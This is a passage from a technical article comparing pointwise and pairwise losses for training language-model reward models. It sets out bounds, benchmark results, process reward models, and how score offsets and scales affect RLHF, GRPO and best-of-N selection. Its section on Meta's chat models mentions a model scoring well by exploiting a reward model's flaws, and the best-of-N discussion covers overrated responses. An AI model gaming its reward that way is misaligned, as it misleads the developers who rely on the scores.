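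The bound for pointwise regression contains a term 2ε that doesn't shrink with more data, even if the misfit comes entirely from the prompt-only part, which doesn't affect which response is best. Differencing removes this term. It also divides F × R by the total number of responses instead of the number of prompts. With 800 prompts and 512 responses to each, this makes the F × R term 512 times smaller, which matters when large offsets make R much bigger than F. Both bounds still contain F²/n, because more responses to the same prompts can't replace new prompts.

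An upper bound doesn't prove that pointwise regression actually goes wrong, so the paper constructs a case where it does. There are two equally common prompts, one easy and one hard, and two kinds of answer, which one can think of as short and long. Short answers are better by 0.125 on both prompts:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Mean score in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
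| Long answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |

The last column reflects how often each kind of answer occurs. Three quarters of the answers are long on the easy prompt, and three quarters are short on the hard prompt. Long answers therefore have the higher mean even though short answers are better on each prompt, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. The learner chooses between two candidate reward models, neither of which can depend on the prompt. The first has the correct gap, with 0.125 for short answers and 0 for long ones, and the second gives each kind of answer its mean. The second has an expected squared error of 0.105, against 0.281 for the first, so pointwise regression selects it and scores long answers higher on every prompt. With 100 prompts, the probability of this mistake is above 99.9%, and it rises with more data. Difference regression selects the first candidate as soon as one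 prompt in the data has both kinds of answer.

How far this applies to real reward models depends on whether they can learn b*. In the example, the candidates can't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. A large language model reads the prompt and might learn most of the offset, which would leave ε small. Lee and colleagues list testing their assumption on language models as future work. They also show that when the misfit depends on the response as well as the prompt, every method's worst-case error grows with ε, so differencing removes the misfit only when it depends on the prompt alone.

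The paper uses prediction error to bound regret, the average shortfall in true reward compared with always choosing the best response. If the error is at most γ², picking the top-scoring response has a regret of at most 2√(C − 1) × γ. C is large if the data rarely include responses that some candidate function would choose. With a pool of 1,000 equally likely responses, C is at most 1,000, so the regret is at most about 63γ. For free text, where any particular long response is extremely improbable, the bound is almost uninformative.

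### Why neither method wins for linear models

For a linear model, which scores a response as a weighted sum of d features, as the last layer of a reward model does, the bounds are, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

pointwise: ε + ε_x × d/n + ε_z × d/n² + (ε_a + v) × d/(nm) + R² × α₀² × d/(nm)²

differences: v × d_C/(nm) + R² × α_C² × d_C/(nm)²

The terms ε_x and ε_a measure how much the misfit varies between prompts and within prompts, and ε_z measures the misfit at its most extreme. All three are zero if the linear model can fit the full reward. The dimension d_C is the number of directions in which responses to the same prompt differ, so it is never larger than d. The factor α₀ measures how extreme a single response's features can be relative to what is typical, and α_C measures the same for a single difference between two responses.

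When there is misfit, the pointwise bound has terms that the pairwise bound lacks. Without misfit, the result depends on the features, and α_C can be far larger than α₀. For example, if a single feature equals 1 for 99% of responses and 2 for the rest, every response helps pointwise regression estimate the feature's weight. But two random responses differ only about 2% of the time, and the remaining pairs contain no information about the weight. Differencing can also have the advantage. If a feature describes only the prompt and is rarely present, pointwise regression has to estimate its weight from a few examples, while differencing cancels it.

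A simulation with 200 prompts and 8 responses each shows both effects. The responses to a prompt mostly came from one side of the feature that mattered, with only 2% from the other. When the reward had no prompt-only part, pointwise regression had lower regret by 0.004. Differencing had lower regret by 0.019 when the prompt-only part's typical size was half that of the signal, and by 0.249 when it was twice that of the signal. Pointwise regression had a large advantage, 0.839, only when the data included no responses from the other side, so the differences contained no information about the feature.

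### Results on language model responses

The main experiment used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets of chat, mathematics, programming and summarization. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each prompt. Three existing reward models scored the responses: ArmoRM and two models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen3. Lee and colleagues represented each response by the average of the language model's final vectors, which have 3,072 entries, and fitted linear models with a penalty on large weights. They trained on 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 scored responses each, then used the fitted models to choose the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts.

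With 512 scored responses per prompt, differencing reduced regret by 9.7% for the Llama-based labels, 13.0% for the Qwen3-based labels and 24.0% for ArmoRM's. The improvement was statistically significant for all three with 64 or more responses. With fewer, differencing had no consistent advantage, and the researchers conclude that the better loss depends on how many scored responses each prompt has.

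Human-rated datasets are far below that threshold. HelpSteer2 has two rated responses per prompt, and the InstructGPT annotators ranked at most nine. The finding is more relevant to developers who use a reward model or another program to score many responses per prompt. The experiment doesn't show why differencing helped, since it didn't measure how much of each score depended on the prompt alone.

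All of this theory concerns squared error on differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-offs hold for the Bradley-Terry loss. They tried a logistic pairwise loss in one experiment, where a reward model guided a search through the steps of mathematical solutions. The labels were estimates of how often each step led to a correct answer. On 100 test problems, the search solved 16 with a linear reward model trained on pairs and 15 with one trained on the estimates themselves. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Each figure comes from a single search run, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

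## Accuracy of the two kinds of reward model on matched data

Experiments on which loss gives the more accurate reward model have had mixed results since 2017, when Christiano and colleagues found that training on comparisons worked better than training on exact reward totals for simulated robots, but not consistently better for Atari games. Later experiments on language models are often hard to interpret because the data, labels or starting model changed along with the loss.

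### What has to stay the same

For a fair comparison, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues require that both models train on the same prompts and responses, that each learn from labels annotators gave in the format its loss needs rather than from converted ones, and that the labels be accurate enough for a difference to show. Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters scored below 60% on the harder chat questions of the benchmark RewardBench after training on any of three noisier datasets, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. Guessing gives 50%, so with the noisier data even a clearly better loss might have gone unnoticed.

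A fair comparison also requires both reward models to start from the same language model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models. With the same ratings and regression method, the reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.2% on RewardBench, the one from gemma-2-9b-it scored 88.1%, and the one from Llama-3.1-8B, before its instruction training, scored 72.9%. A developer who changed both the base model and the loss could easily credit the loss with a gain that came from the base model.

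### What pairwise accuracy measures

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Its pairs fall into four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and the overall score is the mean of the four accuracies.

This test closely resembles the Bradley-Terry training task. When a model scores the preferred response no higher than the other, the loss on that pair is at least log 2 ≈ 0.693. The share of misordered pairs therefore can't exceed the mean loss divided by 0.693. With a mean loss of 0.2, for example, at most 29% of pairs are misordered.

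Squared error is less closely related to accuracy than a ranking loss is. A regression model misorders a pair only if its errors on the two responses differ by at least the gap between their labels. If it scores the better response 0.4 too low and the worse one 0.4 too high, it will still order responses labeled 4 and 1 correctly, but not responses labeled 3 and 2.5. It can also reduce its squared error by predicting the average label of a prompt's responses more accurately, which doesn't change how it orders them.

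Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of scores within each prompt. The best pairwise model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one. This doesn't lower the model's accuracy on the benchmark, and a regression model gains no accuracy by keeping its scores near the 0–4 scale of its labels, so if the format favors either loss, it favors the pairwise one.

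Accuracy also depends on who decided which response was better. People labelled some Chat-Hard subsets and GPT-4 labelled others. The model with scores down to −33.5 came within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on each subset labelled by people, but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgments, which may explain the difference. However, Ahrabian and colleagues had three doctoral students recheck 50 of the prompts that their best models most often got wrong, and the students' majority vote agreed with the benchmark on 98% of them.

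### The HelpSteer2-Preference experiment

In 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran what they describe as the first head-to-head comparison on matched data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ratings and comparisons of the same responses by the same annotators. They trained regression models on the ratings and Bradley-Terry models on the comparisons, using the plain loss, the margin loss, or the loss scaled by strength of preference for the latter. They also trained Bradley-Terry models that started from the trained helpfulness regression model instead of from Llama.

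| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five ratings | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Plain, started from regression | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin, started from regression | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
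| Scaled, started from regression | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Every model in the table scored at least 95.0 on Chat, the fourth category. The best regression model scored 93.0 and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7, which the team considered about equally good. The team also concluded that using all the information in the labels mattered more than the format. Unlike the plain loss, the scaled loss and the ratings both reflect how strong a preference is.

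Most of these differences are small compared with the noise. If the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench were independent draws from a larger pool, an accuracy of 93% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The standard error of a difference between two models would be at most about 0.7 points, and lower if both tend to fail on the same prompts. A gap of 0.3 points is negligible, but the 1.5-point gap between helpfulness regression and plain Bradley-Terry might be real.

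Training adds further variation. Xie and colleagues repeated a comparison of two pairwise losses on a small model with five random seeds, and their reported standard error implies that the gain varied by about 1.4 points from seed to seed. A 70-billion-parameter model may be more stable, but one of the team's own checks suggests caution. They removed 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts because the wording overlapped with RewardBench prompts, then retrained the model that had scored 93.7. The retrained model scored 93.3, a drop larger than the gap between the best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch.

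For each method, the team tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the highest RewardBench score. This probably made all the scores somewhat too high, but the effect on the differences between methods should be smaller because every method had the same search over learning rates and checkpoints. For the five-rating model, the team also used RewardBench results to choose the weights of the ratings, but that model still scored below the one trained on helpfulness alone.

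The highest score, 93.7, came from a model trained first by regression on ratings and then with the scaled loss on comparisons. To test whether the comparisons helped, the team repeated the second stage with pairs made from the ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model's 93.0, which suggests that the comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. But only the scaled loss improved on the regression model, while the plain loss lowered the score to 92.7 and the margin loss left it at 93.0.

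Training in the opposite order, with a regression model initialized from the scaled Bradley-Terry model, gave 92.2. The team attributes this result to a very large squared error at the start of training, because the Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from about −35 to 5 while the helpfulness labels lay between 0 and 4.

The experiment also tested filtering the comparisons. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the 93.7 model's score to 92.7, and using all annotations instead of the three closest lowered it further to 92.3. Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering generally made their reward model worse. Filtering may have helped here because each pair had several annotators, whose answers the team could check against each other.

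### Forty smaller language models

Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same two sets of labels. They trained each one as a plain Bradley-Terry model, with one pass through the comparisons, and as a regression model that predicts five ratings, with two passes through the ratings. They tried ten learning rates for each method. They chose the Bradley-Terry checkpoints and the weights of the five ratings on held-out HelpSteer2-Preference pairs, whereas Wang's team used RewardBench.

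Regression won for 37 of the 40 models, by 13 points on average across all 40:

| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| gemma-2b-it | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 59.0 | 61.6 |

The researchers write that the gap is much smaller for stronger base models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it, and that it might disappear at 70 billion parameters, as Wang's results would suggest. Within the range they tested, however, the average gap was larger for larger models. It was about 5 points for the 12 models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and about 16 for the other 28. The largest model, Falcon3-10B, had the largest gap, at 28.2 points.

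Some of the Bradley-Terry scores are so low that training probably failed. Falcon3-7B scored 96.6% on the easy Chat category after regression and 50.6% after Bradley-Terry training, which is no better than guessing. The pairwise loss alone can't explain this, because the plain 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons scored 97.5% on Chat. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry method.

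One possible cause is that training on pairs took fewer updates than training on ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference has 6,766 training pairs, so one pass in batches of 64 pairs takes about 106 updates, 20 of them at a reduced learning rate. Two passes through roughly 20,000 rated responses in batches of 64 take about 625 updates. More passes over the pairs might not have helped, since Wang's team found that a second pass made their Bradley-Terry models overfit.

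The labels were not fully matched either. The regression models could learn from responses in the near-tied and widely disputed pairs that HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out. They also had about 100,000 ratings, five for each response, while the ranking models had 6,766 choices. The missing pairs are unlikely to account for most of the 13-point gap, though. A near-tie has no winner for the plain loss to learn from, and putting the widely disputed pairs back made the 70-billion-parameter model worse.

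The study is good evidence that regression is the more reliable method for a small model with a few thousand prompts and a standard training setup. It doesn't show that regression would stay 13 points ahead if the pairwise models had more data or more stable training.

### One network trained with both losses

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise output and attribute outputs together, using pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and ratings from HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. Each output scored higher than a model trained with its loss alone. With gemma-2b-it, 40,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, joint training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0% for the pairwise output and from 55.8% to 65.4% for the mean of the attribute outputs. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the same data, accuracy for the mean of the attribute outputs rose from 66.0% to 79.9%.

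The regression baselines in this comparison look weak. Ahrabian and colleagues trained regression models on HelpSteer2 from the same two language models and scored 64.6% and 77.6% without any joint training. They chose a weight for each attribute, giving verbosity a negative or zero weight, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues weighted all attributes equally. The jointly trained models beat Ahrabian and colleagues' regression models by only 0.8 and 2.3 points, so most of the apparent gain from joint training may be due to the weak baselines.

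The gain for the pairwise output is harder to dismiss, at 6.8 points with 40,000 pairs and 4.6 points with 400,000 pairs and the much larger UltraFeedback set of ratings. But the joint model trains on two datasets and each baseline on only one, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra responses and labels rather than the second loss. For comparison, training on ten times as many pairs raised the pairwise baseline by 4 points, from 64.2% to 68.2%.

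Zhang, Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the losses might help each other. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so an error in the gap between two responses' scores causes an error at most a quarter as large in the predicted preference probability. If the two scores have independent errors, each with a mean squared error of 0.25, the gap is typically off by √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the probability by no more than about 0.18. Reducing squared error therefore lowers the limit on preference errors.

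They then prove that, with enough data, joint training gives both outputs a lower squared error than separate training. The proof assumes that a single setting of the shared network is right for both tasks, so a second dataset can only add information about it. If annotators favor different qualities when choosing than when rating, training on one loss could make the network worse for the other task.

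### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Developers often train one with binary cross-entropy on steps labelled correct or incorrect. Cross-entropy is a pointwise loss, like squared error, but the two can produce quite different models.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, propose reading a solution both forwards and backwards. Their ordinary forward-reading baselines provide a comparison of three losses on the same data, about 398,000 solutions from a dataset called Math-Shepherd. The ranking loss trains each correct step to score above the correct steps before it and above all the incorrect steps in the same solution, with a margin of 4 for the incorrect ones. To test the models, the researchers used each one to choose among 8 to 128 solutions to a problem, taking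 a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was right, averaged over two test sets and three models that wrote the solutions:

| Base model | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 34.1 | 36.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.7 | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| Deepseek-Math-7B | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

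Ranking did better than squared error in 11 of the 18 settings, including all six with the smallest model, but squared error did better in five of the six with the largest, so neither is better overall. Both usually did better than cross-entropy. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) found that a ranking loss generally outperformed cross-entropy whether training used a quarter, half or three quarters of the data. Squared error might have outperformed cross-entropy there too, which limits what one can conclude from that result.

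The order of the losses changes when the task is to find the first wrong step, or to recognize that there is none. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 such cases, the Qwen-based model's mean F1 score across four subsets was 28.7 with cross-entropy, 23.8 with ranking and 21.3 with squared error. F1 here balances performance on solutions with and without errors. Finding an error requires a cut-off between right and wrong, whereas relative scores are enough to choose the best of several solutions.

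In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) present a pairwise training method called PRISM. They observe that existing process reward models accept too many wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in the PRMBench benchmark, while rejecting only 4.3% of the correct ones. They attribute this partly to unbalanced data, since 73.1% of the steps in a widely used training set are labelled correct, and partly to cross-entropy.

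The researchers argue against cross-entropy with an example in which a correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong alternative scores 0.80, so the order is already right. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is −log 0.85 − log(1 − 0.80). Its slope has magnitude 1/0.20 = 5 for the wrong step and 1/0.85 ≈ 1.2 for the correct one, so training pushes the wrong step's score down about four times as hard as it pushes the correct step's score up. The researchers fear that this also suppresses the sound reasoning the two steps share. With the pairwise loss, the slope has a magnitude of about 0.49 for both steps.

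In the most direct test, the Qwen model was trained further with each loss on the same correct and incorrect steps. The share of incorrect steps accepted fell to 67.3% with cross-entropy and to 61.8% with the pairwise loss. Because the steps were the same, label balance can't explain the difference. But this share, the false-positive rate, depends on the cut-off score for accepting a step, and the pairwise loss doesn't determine how high the scores are overall. Further pairwise training could lower the scores of correct and incorrect steps alike, which would reduce false positives without improving how well the model ranks correct steps above incorrect ones. A fair comparison would set each model's cut-off so that both reject the same share of correct steps, but only false-positive rates are reported for this test.

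The full method gradually introduces harder pairs, which it creates by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step at an earlier point. For example, a final answer placed before the working may be true but doesn't follow yet. The finished model accepted 47.1% of wrong steps and rejected 12.7% of correct ones. The average of these two error rates was 29.9%, compared with 36.8% for the original model and 36.5% for a cross-entropy model trained on the enlarged data. However, PRISM made little difference on ProcessBench. After its third training round, its F1 score was 0.6 points above the original model's on grade-school problems, 0.2 below on the MATH subset and 1.9 below on olympiad problems.

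Pairwise training on steps has another weakness if every comparison is between steps that follow the same earlier steps, or prefix. Adding a constant to the scores of all steps that follow one prefix then leaves the loss unchanged, just as adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does when annotators compare whole responses. A search that keeps several partial solutions has to compare steps that follow different prefixes. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model trained only with a pairwise margin loss may lose the ability to make these comparisons, and combines the margin loss with squared error on estimated step values. Dropping the margin loss made the search less accurate, so each loss appears to provide a benefit that the other doesn't.

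### Written judgments and a production system

Some reward models write out a judgment instead of returning a number directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read both responses, write a comparison like their annotators' comparisons, and name the better response. This model scored 88.1% on RewardBench, and a version trained to name the winner without giving reasons scored 90.0%. Both scored below all their single-score models. They had only about 6,600 examples and caution that other data could lead to a different conclusion. Writing a judgment can also take hundreds of tokens, while producing a single score takes about as much computation as generating one token.

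Agrawal and colleagues report that two models that write out their assessments of reasoning steps caught more wrong steps on PRMBench than the single-score Qwen model, but also accepted fewer correct ones. ThinkPRM-7B caught 50.9% of the wrong steps and accepted 83.3% of the correct ones, GenPRM-7B caught 73.9% and accepted 52.3%, and the Qwen model caught 30.7% and accepted 95.4%. The models also differ in training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of writing.

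Large commercial systems still use pairwise training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 generations of chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025. Meta trained its main reward model from Llama 3.1 70B, using the Bradley-Terry loss on annotators' rankings of alternative replies. The paper calls this model "pointwise" because it scores each reply separately, although its loss is pairwise. A second model reads two replies together and predicts which one is preferred. Reinforcement learning used only the first model's scores, but evaluation used both models to make it harder for a chat model to do well by exploiting one model's flaws.

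The team filtered its pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not learn to prefer replies for these features alone. It also used cross-entropy to train classifiers on single replies to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. The team used these predictions to help select examples for further training. It relied mainly on annotators' preferences because it could control the quality and mix of that data, while user behavior remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

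## Using the score in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N selection

A training algorithm or data filter may depend on more than the order of a reward model's scores. One can find out what it depends on by changing the scores and checking whether the result changes. The table covers adding a number to every score for one prompt (a new offset), multiplying every score by a positive number (a new scale), and widening some gaps between scores more than others while keeping the order.

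| Use | New offset | New scale | Uneven gaps, same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| KL-penalized optimum | no effect | same as changing β | changes the result |
| Group-normalized reinforcement learning | no effect | no effect | changes the result |
| One threshold for all prompts | changes the result | changes the result | changes the result |
| Sum of two models' scores | no effect | matters if only one model changes | changes the result |
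| Lowest score among several models | matters if only one model changes | matters if only one model changes | changes the result |

The last two rows assume that the program compares responses to the same prompt.

### Selection and the KL-penalized optimum

If four answers to the egg question score 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, best-of-four returns the first. It would return the same answer if we added 3 to every score, multiplied every score by 5, or raised the 0.9 to 9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) shifted and rescaled their reward models' scores after running their experiments, and noted that this doesn't affect best-of-N.

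Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the KL-penalized optimum, but multiplying every score by 5 has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 5 did in the egg example. A β that works for one pairwise reward model may therefore be far too strong for another that ranks responses identically but has wider gaps between scores because it trained for longer.

Retuning β solves this if all the gaps differ by the same factor, but not if the factor varies between prompts. In the earlier example of recipes and poems, noisier judgments halved the learned gap for the poems, although the real difference in quality was the same. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β is 2, the optimal policy writes the better recipe 94% of the time and the better poem 80% of the time.

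### How an offset affects training

Adding an offset to the reward for each prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change the updates a policy receives during training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) calls an algorithm invariant if it makes identical updates under any two reward functions that differ only by such an offset. Direct preference optimization and the paper's own pairwise method are invariant, but PPO is not.

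Adding the same offset to every reward can make the simplest reinforcement learning update noisier without changing its average. This update draws one response and changes the policy in proportion to the reward times the slope of that response's log-probability. Suppose a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of egg answer A against B, and the policy currently writes A with probability 0.4. The slope is then 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. With rewards of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the update is +0.54 for A and −0.08 for B, for an average of +0.168. After adding 3 to both rewards, the updates are +2.34 and −1.28. The average is still +0.168, but the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 1.77, so estimating the right direction equally well takes about 34 times as many samples.

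PPO reduces this noise by subtracting the expected reward, which a second network, the value model, predicts. With a pairwise reward model, the value model has to learn an arbitrary offset for every prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids this. As Wu describes it, GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. The four egg scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.255, so they become 1.57, −1.18, 0 and −0.39. Adding a constant to all four scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, would not change these results.

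The relative sizes of the gaps still matter. If the best answer scored 9 instead of 0.9, the normalized scores would be 1.73, −0.62, −0.54 and −0.57. Training would discourage the three weaker answers about equally, although one is clearly worse than the other two. Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. Scores of 0.509, 0.502, 0.505 and 0.504 normalize to the same values as the original four, even though they are nearly equal.

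### Comparing prompts and combining rewards

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine the reward model's offset for that prompt. Pairwise reward models suit RLHF largely because the RLHF optimum doesn't depend on this offset, but some other uses of the score do.

Suppose a developer keeps every response that scores above 0.55 as training data. The egg answers score 0.9 and 0.2, and two poems score 0.6 and 0.5, so the filter keeps the better response to each prompt. Adding 3 to both egg scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but the filter now also keeps the worse egg answer, which recommends two minutes. *Poolwise* (2026), which concerns selection across prompts, measures this effect by the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. Here it rises from 0 to 97%. A pairwise loss allows any share from 0 up to, but not including,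 100%, whereas squared error on ratings pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating.

Nie and colleagues compared reward scores across prompts to estimate how difficult the prompts were when balancing the training data for Meta's chat models. If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, this works only to the extent that the network happens to have learned sensible offsets for each prompt.

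Adding two reward models' scores requires comparable scales. Suppose response X scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while response Y scores 1.0 and 0.6. X wins by 2.1 to 1.6. Dividing the helpfulness scores by five preserves their ranking, but Y then wins by 0.8 to 0.5. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change which response has the higher sum, but it can change the winner in a cautious ensemble that takes the lowest score from several models. Suppose one model scores X at 2 and Y at 1, and another scores X at 0.5 and Y at 1.5. Y has the higher minimum, but adding 3 to the second model's scores makes X the winner.

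### Repairing the scale and offset

Centering subtracts the same number from all of a reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues chose the number that made the initial policy's average score zero. Centering makes reward models easier to compare with each other, but it doesn't change the score differences between prompts.

Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch and divides by its standard deviation. If the batch mixes prompts, their offsets remain. With the shifted egg scores of 3.9 and 3.2 and poem scores of 0.6 and 0.5, whitening gives 1.22 and 0.76 for the egg answers and −0.95 and −1.02 for the poems, so both egg answers look good and both poems look bad. GRPO avoids this by normalizing each prompt's scores separately.

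Subtracting a reference response's score from the score of another response to the same prompt removes the offset exactly, because both scores contain it. The difference measures how much better that response is than the reference, but not whether that response is good.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) adds a further step, which replaces the score with

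log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference response's score. The transformed reward rises almost linearly below the reference and flattens quickly above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by about 10. With transformed scores, it multiplies them by only about 1.01. This seems reasonable, since people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The paper recommends a reference score at the 85th percentile of the base model's responses, which is high but within the model's reach.

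The transformation also changes how rewards combine. If one response scores 5 above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for safety, and another scores 1 above it for both, the raw sums tie at 2. The transformed sums are −3.06 and −0.63, so a large gain in helpfulness no longer makes up for poor safety. The two reward models still need sensible scales, because the transformation fixes only the offset.

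Calibration corrects the scale of a reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues trained on labels that always named the response with the higher true score, however small the difference, so the reward models' predicted probabilities were unreliable. They multiplied each model's scores by the factor that best fitted a validation set labelled with probabilities. For example, if a score gap of 4 predicts 98% agreement but only 80% of people agree, the factor for that gap is 1.39/4 ≈ 0.35. A developer can also fit a line from pairwise scores to human ratings. One line for all prompts puts the scores in the same units as the ratings, but correcting each prompt's offset requires at least one rating for that prompt, or a model that can predict the offset.

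### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

A larger N gives best-of-N more chances to pick a response that the reward model overrates. How much harm this does depends on how one measures the reward model's errors and the quality of the chosen response.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error, ε², on responses from the reference model. They measure regret, the shortfall in expected true reward against a better comparison policy. Their bound for best-of-N is, apart from constant factors,

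R × C × log(R/ε)/N + ε × √N

R is the largest possible reward. C is how many times more probable the comparison policy's responses are, on average, under that policy than under the reference model. If the comparison policy draws evenly from the reference model's best 1% of responses, C is 100. The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a bad response with a high score.

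With the best choice of N, the regret shrinks like ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N can do no better. The best possible method achieves a regret of ε × √C. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large. Best-of-N matches the better rate if no response is more than a moderate number of times as probable under the comparison policy as under the reference model, a condition the best-1% policy meets.

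Their alternative samples each response with probability

π_ref(y | x) × max(0, r(x, y) − λ)/b

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and b controls caution. A response's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially, so one badly overrated response has less influence. An offset moves λ by the same amount and cancels, while a change of scale acts like a change of b. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the alternative's did not fall.

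Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that squared error is a strange measure for a method that uses only order. They compare these two errors, where r̂ is the learned reward, r is the true reward, and y and y′ are drawn independently from the reference model:

squared error: E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²]

pairwise error: E[|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r(y, y′)|]

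The function φ_r(y, y′) is 1 if y has the higher reward, 0 if y′ does, and ½ if they tie. Without ties, the pairwise error is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

A reward model can have a low pairwise error and a high squared error, or the reverse. If the true rewards of the two egg answers are 0.9 and 0.2 and the model returns 9 and 2, the pairwise error is zero but the mean squared error is 34.4. For the reverse case, suppose a tenth of responses have a reward of 1, the rest have rewards spread between 0 and 0.005, and the model scores each response 0.01 too high or too low at random. The mean squared error is only 0.0001. But when both responses come from the low group, their errors have opposite signs half the time, which makes their order random. The model therefore misorders a quarter of those pairs, or about 20% of all pairs. These mistakes barely reduce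 the expected reward, although each one counts fully as a pairwise error.

Sriraman and Block also replace expected reward with the win rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference model, with ties counting as half. With a perfect reward model and no ties, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1), which is already 99% at N = 100. For a pairwise error e, best-of-N's win rate falls short of the comparison policy's by at most, apart from constants,

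N × e × log(1/e) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/e)

E_M is the sum, over all responses, of any amount by which a response's probability under the comparison policy exceeds M times its probability under the reference model. For the best-1% policy, E_M is 0.5 at M = 50 and zero from M = 100. The first term has a factor of N because best-of-N selection makes any response at most N times as likely as it is under the reference model, so it can amplify the reward model's errors at most N times.

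They then prove that any method that samples and scores responses has, in some cases, a shortfall at least on the order of the smallest value of M × e + E_M over all M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound, so no such method can have a much better worst-case guarantee. But the guarantee is weak at realistic accuracy. The best reward model that Razin and colleagues trained misordered 34% of pairs of their policy's own responses. With that error, ignoring constants, the first term at N = 3 exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall in win rate. In practice best-of-N often works with far larger N, presumably because the errors aren't concentrated among the top-scoring responses as they are in the worst case.

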